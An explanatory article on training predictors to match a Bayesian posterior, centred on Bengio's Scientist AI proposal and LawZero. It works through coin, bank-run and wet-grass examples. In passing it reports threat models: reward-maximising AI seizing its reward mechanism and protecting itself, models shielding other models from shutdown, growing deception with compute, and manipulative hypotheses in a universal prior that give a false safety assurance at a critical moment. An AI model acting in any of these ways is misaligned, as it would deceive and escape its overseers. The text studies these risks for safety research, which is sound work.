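# Training predictive models to match a Bayesian posterior: the single optimum, the error of approximation, and how to bound it

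## What it means to train a model towards a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference revises the probabilities of a set of hypotheses as data come in. It weights each hypothesis's initial probability by how well the hypothesis accounts for the data to give new probabilities, called the posterior. A few lines of arithmetic give the exact posterior for a small problem, but a large problem requires a sum that no computer can finish, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the posterior.

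The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued since 2023 that this kind of training could produce AI systems that are both capable and honest, and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025, is trying to build one. Training lowers a number called the loss. Bengio's argument relies on the loss in his proposal being lowest for only one model, the one that gives the posterior's answer to every question. Real training stops short of that minimum, and how much this matters is still disputed.

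### One coin, ten tosses

A coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and ten tosses give seven heads and three tails. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The *prior* assigns probability to the hypotheses before the tosses are seen, and a uniform prior spreads it evenly over them. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis, which for this sequence is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to total one. The result is the *posterior*, written P_n after n observations. Here its density is 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ = 0.7 but is broad. At θ = 0.5, a fair coin, the density is still 44% of its peak value.

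To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the *posterior predictive*, and here it gives heads a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.667. Maximum likelihood, the more common method, uses only the hypothesis that fits the data best, θ = 0.7, and so gives heads a probability of 0.70.

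The two methods differ by only three percentage points on a single toss, but they differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the chance that the next ten tosses all land tails. Maximum likelihood gives 0.3¹⁰, about one in 169,000, while the posterior predictive gives about one in 1,230. The posterior predictive is higher because the posterior gives some weight to coins that favour tails, and those coins supply most of the probability of such a run.

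In his 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued that maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can lead a system to settle on one explanation and ignore other plausible ones, and that such a system will sometimes be confidently wrong. More data may not fix this, because several causal explanations can fit even infinitely many observations if nobody has run the experiments that would distinguish them. He proposed keeping all the plausible hypotheses and rejecting an action if any of them predicts major harm.

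Now let a trained model do the predicting. Call it the *predictor*, Q. It receives a *query*, which asks how probable y is given x, and returns a probability. For the next toss of the coin it has to produce one number, q. Training needs an *objective*, written J, a number that falls as the answers improve, and a natural choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give it, then average those logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. The result comes out in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With the posterior predictive as the first distribution,

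J(q) = (2/3) ln((2/3)/q) + (1/3) ln((1/3)/(1 − q)).

An answer of 0.5 scores 0.057 nats, and the maximum-likelihood answer of 0.70 scores 0.0026. Only q = 2/3 scores zero, which is the *global minimum*, the lowest value that J takes anywhere.

*Amortised inference* means training one network to output posterior answers directly, so that most of the computing happens once, in training, and not afresh at every query. The training doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, which for the coin is 2/3. A program could draw a value of θ at random from the uniform prior, toss that simulated coin eleven times, show the network the first ten results and score it on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the eleventh. Over millions of rounds, there will be many in which the first ten tosses include seven heads, and in about two thirds of those the eleventh toss is also heads. The best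 answer the network can learn for seven heads is therefore 0.667, although nobody wrote that number into the program. Bengio liked this route because a larger network and longer training can improve the approximation to the posterior fixed by the existing data, without any new observations.

### Where three kinds of training would end up

Developers train most large language models in two stages. First the model learns to predict the next piece of human-written text. Then reinforcement learning pushes it towards responses that people, or programs that stand in for them, rate highly. Each stage has its own optimum, and considering what a perfect model would do at each helps show what Bengio objects to.

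A perfect imitator reproduces the distribution of human text. This optimum is also unique in the ideal case, since only one distribution matches what people write, so having a single optimum does not by itself set Bengio's proposal apart. The trouble is that the imitator predicts what a person would probably write next. If a tenth of the writers in some setting claim that the Earth is flat, the perfect imitator claims it a tenth of the time. It also reproduces flattery, lies and pleas for survival as often as people write them. In a 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio blamed training by imitation for behaviour such as models protecting other models from shutdown, which he found hard to explain as a by-product of reward.

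A perfect reward-maximiser does whatever earns the most reward, but several quite different behaviours can earn the same maximum, and the objective does not rank the honest one above the others. Worse, the reward depends on an answer's effects, so if raters like agreement, the optimum includes agreeing with them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues, citing earlier theoretical work, that the best strategy for a system that can seize control of its own reward mechanism is to do so and then protect itself. On this account, further training brings a capable system closer to that strategy.

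Posterior matching treats the same human text as evidence to be explained. When someone writes "the Earth is flat", the observation is that they wrote it, and the predictor has to assign probabilities to the possible reasons. A round Earth with some mistaken people on it explains the rest of the data far better than a flat Earth does. The optimal predictor gives the probability that the claim is true, given the prior and everything observed.

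This should appeal to anyone who worries about deception, because a model exactly at the minimum cannot choose answers for their effects. Suppose a gambler will bet his house on the next toss and will follow whatever the predictor tells him. A system that learned from rewards might have reason to shift its answer up or down, depending on what the gambler's win or loss would bring it. The posterior predictive is 0.667 whether he bets or not, because the prior and data determine it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty in about these terms: the prior, the model class and the data determine the outputs, and no preference about an answer's consequences influences them.

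A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. If the coin is fair, the exact posterior answer of 0.667 differs from the true probability by 0.167. Further training on the same data cannot remove this *model error*. A predictor that answers 0.70 also has a *posterior error* of 0.033, the distance between its answer and the exact posterior's. Training towards a posterior reduces only the posterior error. Someone could also deliberately choose the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads its users towards harm. Bengio and colleagues name this as a separate concern, and having a single optimum does not protect against it.

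### How the claim developed

The proposal goes back to Bengio's May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, which modelled a safe system on an idealised scientist who builds theories but runs no experiments. One network would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A second would learn from the first to answer questions, and so approximate the posterior predictive. People could then block any action whose estimated probability of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold of their choosing. Bengio wrote that as networks grow and train for longer, "we are guaranteed that they will converge toward the Bayesian optimal answers". The post gives no rate for this convergence and no bound on the error before the networks converge.

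In the more careful 2024 post, Bengio proposed a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, halving the probability for each extra bit of length. He then described three errors an approximate posterior can make. It can include bad hypotheses, which mostly makes it too cautious. It can include the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities, which further tuning can correct. Or it can miss a hypothesis that has high probability under the true posterior. He feared this last error because the system may then classify a harmful action as safe. In the coin problem, a network that missed every value of θ below one half would assign far too low a probability to a run of ten tails. Sampling from the network will not reveal the missing hypotheses, because it almost never generates hypotheses that it assigns very low probability. Bengio suggested searching more widely during training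 and including hypotheses from the human literature among the candidates. He still held that more compute could in principle drive the errors to zero.

The February 2025 paper kept the name Scientist AI from the title of the 2024 post and made the single optimum an explicit part of the safety case. Bengio and colleagues described an objective with "a single optimal solution" and listed that uniqueness among their ways of preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging. They argued that more computing power makes a model more likely to closely approach this optimum, and contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute. The paper makes its argument without equations.

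*Safety from Honesty* supplied the equations in June 2026. It requires an objective that acts as a divergence from P_n, so that Q = P_n at the exact minimum. It also adds a condition that earlier versions had stated only loosely, *consequence-invariance*, which means that the training process may never reward, rank or select a predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers. This condition applies to every step of training, whereas a single optimum constrains only the finished model. From these requirements and some further assumptions, the paper derives an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. However, its claims about accuracy concern the limit of unlimited data and computation, and it leaves corrections for finite samples and finite compute out of scope. Three years after the first post, the promise of convergence has a formal statement,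 but there is still no figure for how far a real network will be from the posterior.

### What exists today

LawZero has published a design for Scientist AI and a mathematical case for it, but not a trained Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 paper, a non-technical overview and one experiment. In that experiment, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activations of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could often identify it with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but not to whether a network can match a posterior over statements about the world. In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI as in development.

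The method is also incomplete. Before training, a program has to turn raw text into statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Bengio and colleagues specify what this program must achieve but do not supply a completed algorithm. When LawZero (2026) announced the paper on 2 July, it called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and said the team was proposing experiments to test those assumptions.

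LawZero's funding has come faster than its results. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany, which will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, when *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that its immediate goal was a *guardrail* for other companies' models, a rule that withholds an answer or action when its predicted risk of harm is too high. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a book excerpt from November, puts the first demonstration of working products in 2027.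 The same month Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero had shifted its research towards shorter-term goals to have an effect sooner.

Because of the hurry to build it, the first version will be a "scrappy system", Bengio told 80,000 Hours. The mathematics probably will not apply to it, because it will not meet all the conditions. He thinks it would probably be fine as a guardrail anyway, but the system is untested, and the existence of a single optimum is little evidence for his view.

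Any predictor that LawZero trains will stop somewhere above the minimum. In the coin example, an answer of 0.632 is too low and an answer of 0.70 is too high, but both score 0.0026 nats, so J does not distinguish between them. The difference is harmless with a single query. But a predictor that takes questions about the whole world can spread its errors over an enormous number of answers, and the objective measures only their sum. This leaves open how much of the claim still holds when training stops early.

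## Specifying a target with exactly one correct answer

The coin problem had one right answer because its wording specified the problem completely. Someone who has handled thousands of ordinary coins might start with a prior concentrated around one half, such as the beta distribution with both parameters at 50. After the same seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss would then be 57/110, or about 0.518, instead of 0.667. Each figure is exact for its prior. A posterior is defined only relative to a prior, a dataset and a set of questions, so the training target is undefined until the designer has chosen all three.

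In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues start from a countable collection of statements, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Each statement is true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, while "Hello!" does not, although "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. The hypotheses are causal models, programs that specify how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. The prior, P_0, gives every causal model a positive probability. The dataset D_n lists n statements observed to be true. A query is a pair (x, y) built from statements with "and" and "not", and its answer is

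P_n(y | x) = P_0(x and y and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n).

Once the prior and data are fixed, this is a single number whenever the denominator is above zero.

The data also include the fact that these statements were recorded and others were not. If a friend tosses the coin out of sight and mentions only the heads, seven reports of heads are much weaker evidence of bias than seven heads in seven tosses. Bengio and colleagues therefore give each record a variable for which statement was selected. The posterior then depends on assumptions about both the world and how people collect data.

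### Conditions with probability zero

Suppose two coins have probabilities of heads θ₁ and θ₂, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The usual formula for conditional probability can't give the probability of heads on the first coin given that θ₁ and θ₂ are exactly equal, because exact equality has probability zero and the formula gives 0/0.

The natural fix is to condition on the two values being nearly equal and let the tolerance shrink to zero. If "nearly equal" means that their difference is close to zero, every shared value is equally likely in the limit, and the answer tends to 1/2. If it means that their ratio is close to one, the tolerance is wider for large values than for small ones, since 1% of 0.9 is more than 1% of 0.1, so large shared values are more likely and the answer tends to 2/3. Both procedures converge to the same event, and the prior gives no reason to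 prefer either. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, and it means that such a query has no single correct answer to use as a training target.

A countable set of true-or-false statements avoids this problem. The statement "θ₁ and θ₂ fall in the same hundredth of the range" has probability 0.01, and if it is true, the chance of heads is 1/2. "The ratio of θ₁ to θ₂ is within 1% of one" also has probability of about 0.01, but if it is true, the chance of heads is about 2/3. These are different conditions, and each has one correct answer.

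Countability alone does not guarantee this, because an English sentence can state that two quantities are exactly equal. But countably many statements have only countably many finite combinations, so a prior can give positive weight to every consistent combination, which is impossible for a continuum of mutually exclusive values.

A query still has no posterior answer if its condition is contradictory, such as "it rained and did not rain", or if the dataset rules the condition out. Bengio and colleagues claim uniqueness only for conditions with positive probability, but they also ask for an objective with one correct answer to every query in the family. The family therefore has to exclude impossible conditions, or someone has to choose a convention for them. In practice, it can be hard to tell which conditions are impossible. If the prior gives false arithmetic statements zero probability,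 "this 200-digit number is prime" is an impossible condition whenever the number is composite, and finding that out takes a computation.

### Recording claims as claims

Ordinary text would soon break the positive-probability condition. For example, one web page may state that a compound is toxic and another that it is harmless. If a program enters both statements as facts, D_n contains a contradiction, so its prior probability is zero and no posterior exists. The program can avoid this by entering "A claimed that the compound is toxic" and "B claimed that it is harmless", which are both true and can both inform the posterior.

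Suppose the odds that the compound is toxic start at even. Source A would report toxicity with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.3 if it is not, so A's claim raises the odds to 3 to 1. Source B works for the manufacturer and would call the compound harmless with probability 0.8 if it is harmless and 0.4 if it is toxic. If the two sources err independently, B's denial halves the odds to 3 to 2, which is a probability of 0.6. Each record includes its source, venue and date, so the model can learn how far to trust different sources.

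Bengio and colleagues state only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements as plain fact. By default, they record everything else as something that somebody communicated. When a source asserts X, the truth of X must also be among the hidden variables that could explain the assertion. Otherwise a model could become good at predicting what people claim without learning to estimate whether they are right.

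Later evidence cannot correct a statement wrongly put in factual form, because the posterior conditions on every record in D_n and so assigns each one probability one. If the program records "the temperature was 41 degrees", the posterior treats that temperature as certain. Recording "the thermometer displayed 41" instead leaves a broken thermometer as a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will get through, and propose checks on the data and more frequent refusals to answer. Their own example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion that people drew from many measurements, so this step already depends on human judgement.

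The same device handles sentences that may have no truth value. "Torture is wrong" becomes a record that someone said torture is wrong, which is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. The paper claims accuracy only for statements with a determinate truth value, and does not guarantee that the system will converge on moral truth.

### One set of answers, many models

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same uniquely correct answers. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of 100, along with their connections, changes the positions of the weights but not the function the network computes. The layer has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, and if one gives the posterior's answers, they all do.

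Theories can also be duplicates. One causal model might derive an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms, while another does the reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that such pairs are indistinguishable in their framework. Duplicates don't affect the target, because two theories with posterior weights of 0.3 and 0.2 that make identical predictions contribute to every answer exactly as one theory with weight 0.5 would.

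This kind of uniqueness has limits that matter for safety. A proof that a network's answers equal P_n would not show how the network computes them, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its hidden layers might contain deductions that never appear in its answers. The guarantee also covers only a fixed family of queries of bounded length. Even for those queries, a real network stores each answer to a fixed number of binary digits. The coin's 2/3 has no finite binary expansion, so the network could match it only up to rounding.

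### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank's depositors will read the predictor's estimate of the probability that the bank fails this year. If the estimate is below 0.5, they stay calm, and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.9. If nobody announces an estimate, the bank fails with probability 0.2.

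If the announced forecast is 0.3, it is wrong, because the depositors stay calm and the true probability is then 0.1. A forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate once announced, so asking for an accurate forecast does not determine which of the two to give.

The ambiguity would be dangerous if training scored announcements against what happened afterwards. Under a logarithmic score, announcing 0.1 and announcing 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.325 nats. If a calm bank's failure probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, announcing 0.2 would have an expected loss of 0.500 nats, while announcing 0.9 would still have 0.325. Training would then favour the announcement that makes the bank likely to fail, because its outcome would be easier to predict.

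Bengio and colleagues treat the announcement as an *intervention*, written do(). Someone sets the announced figure from outside, and the model computes what follows. Each query then has a single answer. The probability of failure is 0.1 given do(announce 0.1) or do(announce 0.3), and 0.9 given do(announce 0.9).

Intervening differs from ordinary conditioning. If an informed forecaster announces a low figure, that is evidence that the bank's books are sound. Setting the figure from outside removes this evidence, so do(announce 0.1) changes the probabilities of future events but not beliefs about the past, including the state of the books.

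Even the plain query "will the bank fail?" has one posterior answer, an average over the possible announcements, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 70% to a calming figure, after which the bank has a 0.1 probability of failing, and 30% to an alarming one, after which that probability is 0.9, the answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. This answer is correct before any announcement, although announcing it would make it false.

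Bengio and colleagues define their posterior in a language that does not include queries with do(). They point to a known way of rewriting an intervention as an ordinary condition, but leave the construction for later work. Their uniqueness result for ordinary queries therefore does not yet cover the do() queries that this solution needs.

The decision about what to tell the depositors moves to the code around the predictor, called the Scaffold. It searches for a figure that the predictor would still give after that figure was announced. If there are several, it has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is the lower predicted probability of harm, which here selects 0.1. The Scaffold can also withhold the answer.

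Sometimes no consistent figure exists. If a low announced probability of failure made the bank's managers careless, so that the bank failed with probability 0.9, and a high one brought in regulators who cut that probability to 0.1, every announcement would be wrong. The least inaccurate would be 0.5, which is off by 0.4. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to give the least inaccurate figure in such cases.

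Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that if a system uses any rule to pick one self-confirming answer, it could learn to exploit that rule. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted and acted on any subset of it, where the empty subset represents receiving no answer. Several sets may meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, which the system reports.

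To find the smallest set for the bank, we assume that depositors act on the highest failure probability they hear. The procedure starts with 0.2, the failure probability if nothing is announced. Announcing 0.2 keeps depositors calm and lowers the probability to 0.1, so the set grows to {0.1, 0.2}. Announcing any part of that set also keeps them calm and adds no new values, so the report is {0.1, 0.2}. If the failure probability with no announcement were 0.6, the same steps would produce {0.6, 0.9}.

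The report therefore depends heavily on what would happen if the oracle gave no report. In Heitzig's example, a start-up's success has self-confirming probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The baseline is 0.4, and the smallest set leaves out the optimistic values, 0.8 and 0.9. He also offers an even-handed version that starts with all the self-confirming answers. For the bank, it gives {0.1, 0.2, 0.9}, and depositors who act on the worst figure would start a run.

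Heitzig leaves open which version is better. Either one would take discretion away from the oracle, but whoever picks the version still makes a choice that affects the bank. He also places his rule in the Scaffold, since the predictor's posterior is unique without such a rule.

### When the unique answer is wrong

Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem is the main reason to expect a posterior to approach the truth. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and observations are then drawn independently from that hypothesis. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis with probability one as observations accumulate. The hypotheses for which this fails have total prior probability zero, so if there are countably many hypotheses, the result holds for every one with positive prior weight.

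Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a version of this for countable lists and use it to derive bounds on harm. They also show that, on average, each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis over a rival by the KL divergence from the truth to the rival. If the true coin is fair and the rival lands heads 70% of the time, that is 0.087 nats per toss. If the prior gives the fair coin only one chance in a thousand, it takes about 79 tosses on average to reach even odds.

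If the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, no number of coin tosses will help. Suppose the coin is fair, but the prior allows only 0.6 and 0.7 as the probability of heads. After enough tosses, almost all of the posterior's weight is on 0.6, the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, and a perfectly trained predictor outputs 0.6. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that at least one of their causal models be correct. They justify this by arguing that programs of unrestricted length can express every known scientific model. That makes it plausible that a correct model is included, though a very long one would start with very little weight.

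Real text and measurements strain these assumptions because they are not independent draws from one distribution. Bengio and colleagues showed in 2024 that without independence, the posterior may fail to converge on the true theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) draws on older results showing that Bayesian predictions still converge to the true distribution, even when the future differs from the past, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses. Economists and computer scientists call this condition a *grain of truth*.

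The predictor is also part of the world it predicts, and so are the people and machines that try to predict the predictor. A list of hypotheses that contains the truth must therefore describe reasoners that reason about the list itself. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition, known as the grain of truth, hard to satisfy for any non-trivial class of models. They satisfy it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This shows that the condition is coherent for an idealised reasoner, but it gives little reason to think that a network trained on text satisfies it.

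The two errors from the coin problem can now go into one equation. With P* for the true probability,

Q − P* = (Q − P_n) + (P_n − P*).

The first bracket is the posterior error, and the second is the model error, which more data can reduce if the prior gives the truth some probability. The two errors can partly cancel. If the coin is fair, a badly trained predictor that outputs 0.632 is closer to the true 0.5 than the exact posterior's 0.667, and training it further toward the posterior would move it away from the truth.

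### Manipulative hypotheses in a universal prior

A prior can give the truth positive weight, even when the truth is unknown, by including every hypothesis that a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, does this with a *universal prior*, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, much like the prior Bengio proposed in 2024. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that the approach has regained some visibility as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works.

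The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a prior could favour hypotheses that manipulate whoever relies on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that reasoners elsewhere use a universal prior, and that part of the inhabitants' universe serves as a prediction for those reasoners. They would then have a motive to control that part. They could predict accurately for years, so that the data never count against their hypothesis, and then give a false answer when an important decision depends on it.

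The argument depends on program lengths. An ordinary hypothesis about a stream of data must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. The manipulators can write to whatever location has the shortest description. If that makes their program ten bits shorter, it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis and keeps that advantage while both fit the data equally well. By Doob's theorem, the advantage will not last, because false predictions eventually reduce the program's weight, but one false assurance that an action is safe may be enough for the manipulators to achieve their aim.

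Critics have disputed several steps of the malign prior argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to think there was no attack, because inference from the universal prior is correct. If that inference gives weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, he thought, we should take the possibility seriously too. He now gives the argument some credence, with many reservations. One reader who replied to Wyeth suspects that the problem belongs to decision theory, because manipulators gain nothing by invading the prior of someone who would refuse to act as they wish.

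In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not use it to find their targets. A commenter replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, and that manipulators need only a method that takes less computation than the one used by the reasoner they want to fool. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and nobody has measured the program lengths the argument depends on.

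Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If a malicious explanation came to dominate, they argue, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain its data, and its estimates of harm would rise accordingly. This works for a hypothesis that represents the agent and the damage it will do, but less well for Christiano's manipulators, whose program would assign a low probability to harm at exactly the query where they want the action to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues also expect mechanisms capable of serious harm to occupy only a small part of a broad prior, but they assume this without proof. They have to assume separately that the exact posterior would make a safe guardrail.

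A network of realistic size could not simulate a universe full of scheming agents, so it may never represent these hypotheses. That is reassuring, but if they carry much weight in the exact posterior, the network would be safe from them only because its training had failed to match that posterior.

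## Choosing an objective that only the posterior minimises

In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues require an objective J that is zero when the predictor equals the posterior and positive for every other predictor.

Training needs an objective that only the posterior minimises and that a computer can evaluate or estimate without knowing the posterior. The average squared difference between Q(y | x) and P_n(y | x), with positive weight on every query, is minimised only by the posterior, but computing it requires the posterior that the network is being trained to match.

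Bengio and colleagues require that only the posterior minimises the objective J, but they do not construct such an objective. They describe J only as a weighted average of losses on individual queries, without choosing those losses. They ask that queries about harm receive at least a minimum share of the weight, but uniqueness requires every query to have some weight, because J does not depend on the answer to a query with zero weight. They also sketch a way to split J into two parts. One fits explanations to the recorded data, and the other extends those explanations to future events without letting errors about the future change the explanations. They have not analysed whether this split meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

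The posterior assigns some statements, such as proven theorems, a probability of exactly 1, but a trainable network's outputs usually stay strictly between 0 and 1. Such a network can approach the minimum of the loss but never reach it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the loss approaches zero, every output approaches the corresponding posterior probability.

Four families of training methods could supply a usable J. They differ mainly in what they assume a computer can calculate or simulate.

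### Scoring predictions of simulated data

The earlier coin-tossing program, which scores a network's prediction of the eleventh toss, uses the simplest kind of objective. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method and called the trained networks *prior-data fitted networks*. In each training round, a program draws a task from the prior, generates a small dataset from that task and hides one label. The network predicts the hidden label from the rest of the dataset, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. The method requires only a program that can sample from the prior.

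To see where this loss is lowest, let c stand for everything the network sees in a round, and let p(y | c) be the posterior predictive. Among all the rounds that show the network the same c, the hidden outcome is y in a fraction p(y | c) of them. The average loss in those rounds is therefore

−Σ p(y | c) ln q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) ln p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) ln [p(y | c) / q(y | c)],

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which measures how unpredictable the outcome remains, and the network cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network's answer. Averaging over all contexts gives

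excess loss = average over c of KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c)).

The excess is zero only if the network gives the posterior predictive for every context that the simulation can produce.

After seven heads in ten tosses, the correct answer of 0.667 has an average loss of 0.6365 nats, while 0.70 has an average loss of 0.6391. The difference of 0.0026 nats equals the value of J given earlier for this answer. Under the uniform prior, all eleven possible counts of heads are equally common, so a network that answers 0.70 after seven heads and is correct after every other count has an excess loss of just 0.00024 nats overall. A network that used maximum likelihood throughout would have an infinite average loss, because it would give heads a probability of zero after ten tails, and the next toss is heads in one-twelfth of those rounds.

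Aitchison proved in 1975 that no predictor has a higher expected log score than the posterior predictive. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the result with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm. Species' mean lengths vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The posterior predictive for the next insect's length is then a normal distribution with a mean of 13.8 cm and a standard deviation of 2.27 cm.

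A network that outputs a centre and a spread can represent this answer exactly. If its designer had fixed the spread at 2 cm, the best available network would still centre its prediction on 13.8 cm but be overconfident. Its loss after three observations would stay about 0.018 nats above the true minimum, however long training lasted. For this reason, Müller and colleagues' proof that the best network equals the posterior predictive assumes that some setting of the network's weights can represent it.

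Not every loss has the posterior as its only minimum. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the answer q and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average loss for the coin is then 2/3 − q/3, so the best answer is q = 1, whereas squared error has its minimum at the posterior probability of heads, 2/3. *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) studied networks that output decisions, such as how much power conventional generators should produce when wind output is uncertain. It showed that training on the cost of the decision leads to the best decision under the posterior. But many different beliefs about the wind can lead to the same decision, so this loss would not identify the posterior.

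The optimum depends on the source of the examples as well as on the score. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove the uniqueness result for any distribution of tasks, and the minimiser is the posterior predictive for the distribution that supplied the examples. This is the chosen posterior if the examples are simulated from the chosen prior, and the perfect imitator described earlier if they are passages of human text.

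The lowest achievable loss is usually unknown. For the coin, a perfect network would average 0.539 nats over all eleven counts, but computing that figure requires the exact posterior predictive. Without it, someone who saw a network's loss level off at 0.541 could not tell how much error remained. The simulator provides a lower bound, because it draws each coin's θ, and a predictor given θ would average exactly 0.5 nats. The perfect network's other 0.039 nats, which Hülskamp and colleagues call the *context error*, arise because even an exact Bayesian predictor has only ten tosses to learn from.

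The method has a more serious problem at the scale of Scientist AI. A prior-data fitted network takes the whole dataset as input, so to answer queries given D_n, a program would have to simulate entire datasets like D_n, with their books, measurements and arguments, from a prior over all causal models. The 2025 paper instead proposes finding the posterior over theories first and simulating data only from theories that already fit D_n. This requires a different kind of objective.

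### Variational inference

Suppose the grass is wet. Bengio and colleagues used this example in 2025 to show why reasoning from effects to causes is hard. Finding the probability of rain means adding up every other way the grass could have become wet. Assume there are only three possible explanations. For each, let w be its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability that it would make the grass wet.

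| Explanation | Prior × likelihood, w | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Sprinkler alone | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The products add up to Z = 0.04, the prior probability of wet grass, also called the evidence. Dividing each product by Z gives the posterior. This takes seconds with three explanations, but with a vast number of scientific theories, a computer could not add up all the products to find Z, even if it could calculate the product w for any one theory.

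*Variational inference* avoids the sum. The designer chooses a family of manageable distributions q over the explanations, and training looks for the member with the highest *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = Σ q(h) ln [w(h) / q(h)].

A program can estimate this by sampling explanations from q and averaging the logarithm, which requires only w and q. Since w(h) = Z × P_n(h), the formula becomes

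ELBO(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ P_n).

The first term, ln Z, does not depend on q, so the ELBO is highest where the KL divergence is lowest. If q can be any distribution, only the posterior reaches the maximum, which here is ln 0.04, or −3.219. If q gives each explanation a probability of one third, the ELBO is −3.276, and the gap of 0.057 nats is the KL divergence. As with the log score, the best possible value is unknown in advance, because it is ln Z.

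The weakness is the choice of family. As Müller and colleagues note, a typical choice is a factorised distribution, which treats the unknowns as independent. For the wet grass, this means choosing one probability for rain and another for the sprinkler, then multiplying them. But the posterior gives zero probability to "neither rain nor sprinkler", and any q that gives it some probability has an ELBO of minus infinity. A factorised q can avoid this only by giving rain or the sprinkler a probability of 1. The best member of the family gives rain a probability of 1 and the sprinkler a probability of 1/3, while the posterior gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

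This solution has an ELBO of −3.507. It is the optimum for the family, so more computing would not improve it. The optimum may also not be unique. If w for rain alone had been 0.01 instead of 0.02, the family would have had two optima, one giving rain probability 1 and the other giving the sprinkler probability 1. More generally, *Transformers can do Bayesian Clustering* (2025) points out that variational inference need not converge to the true posterior when the designer restricts the form of the distribution.

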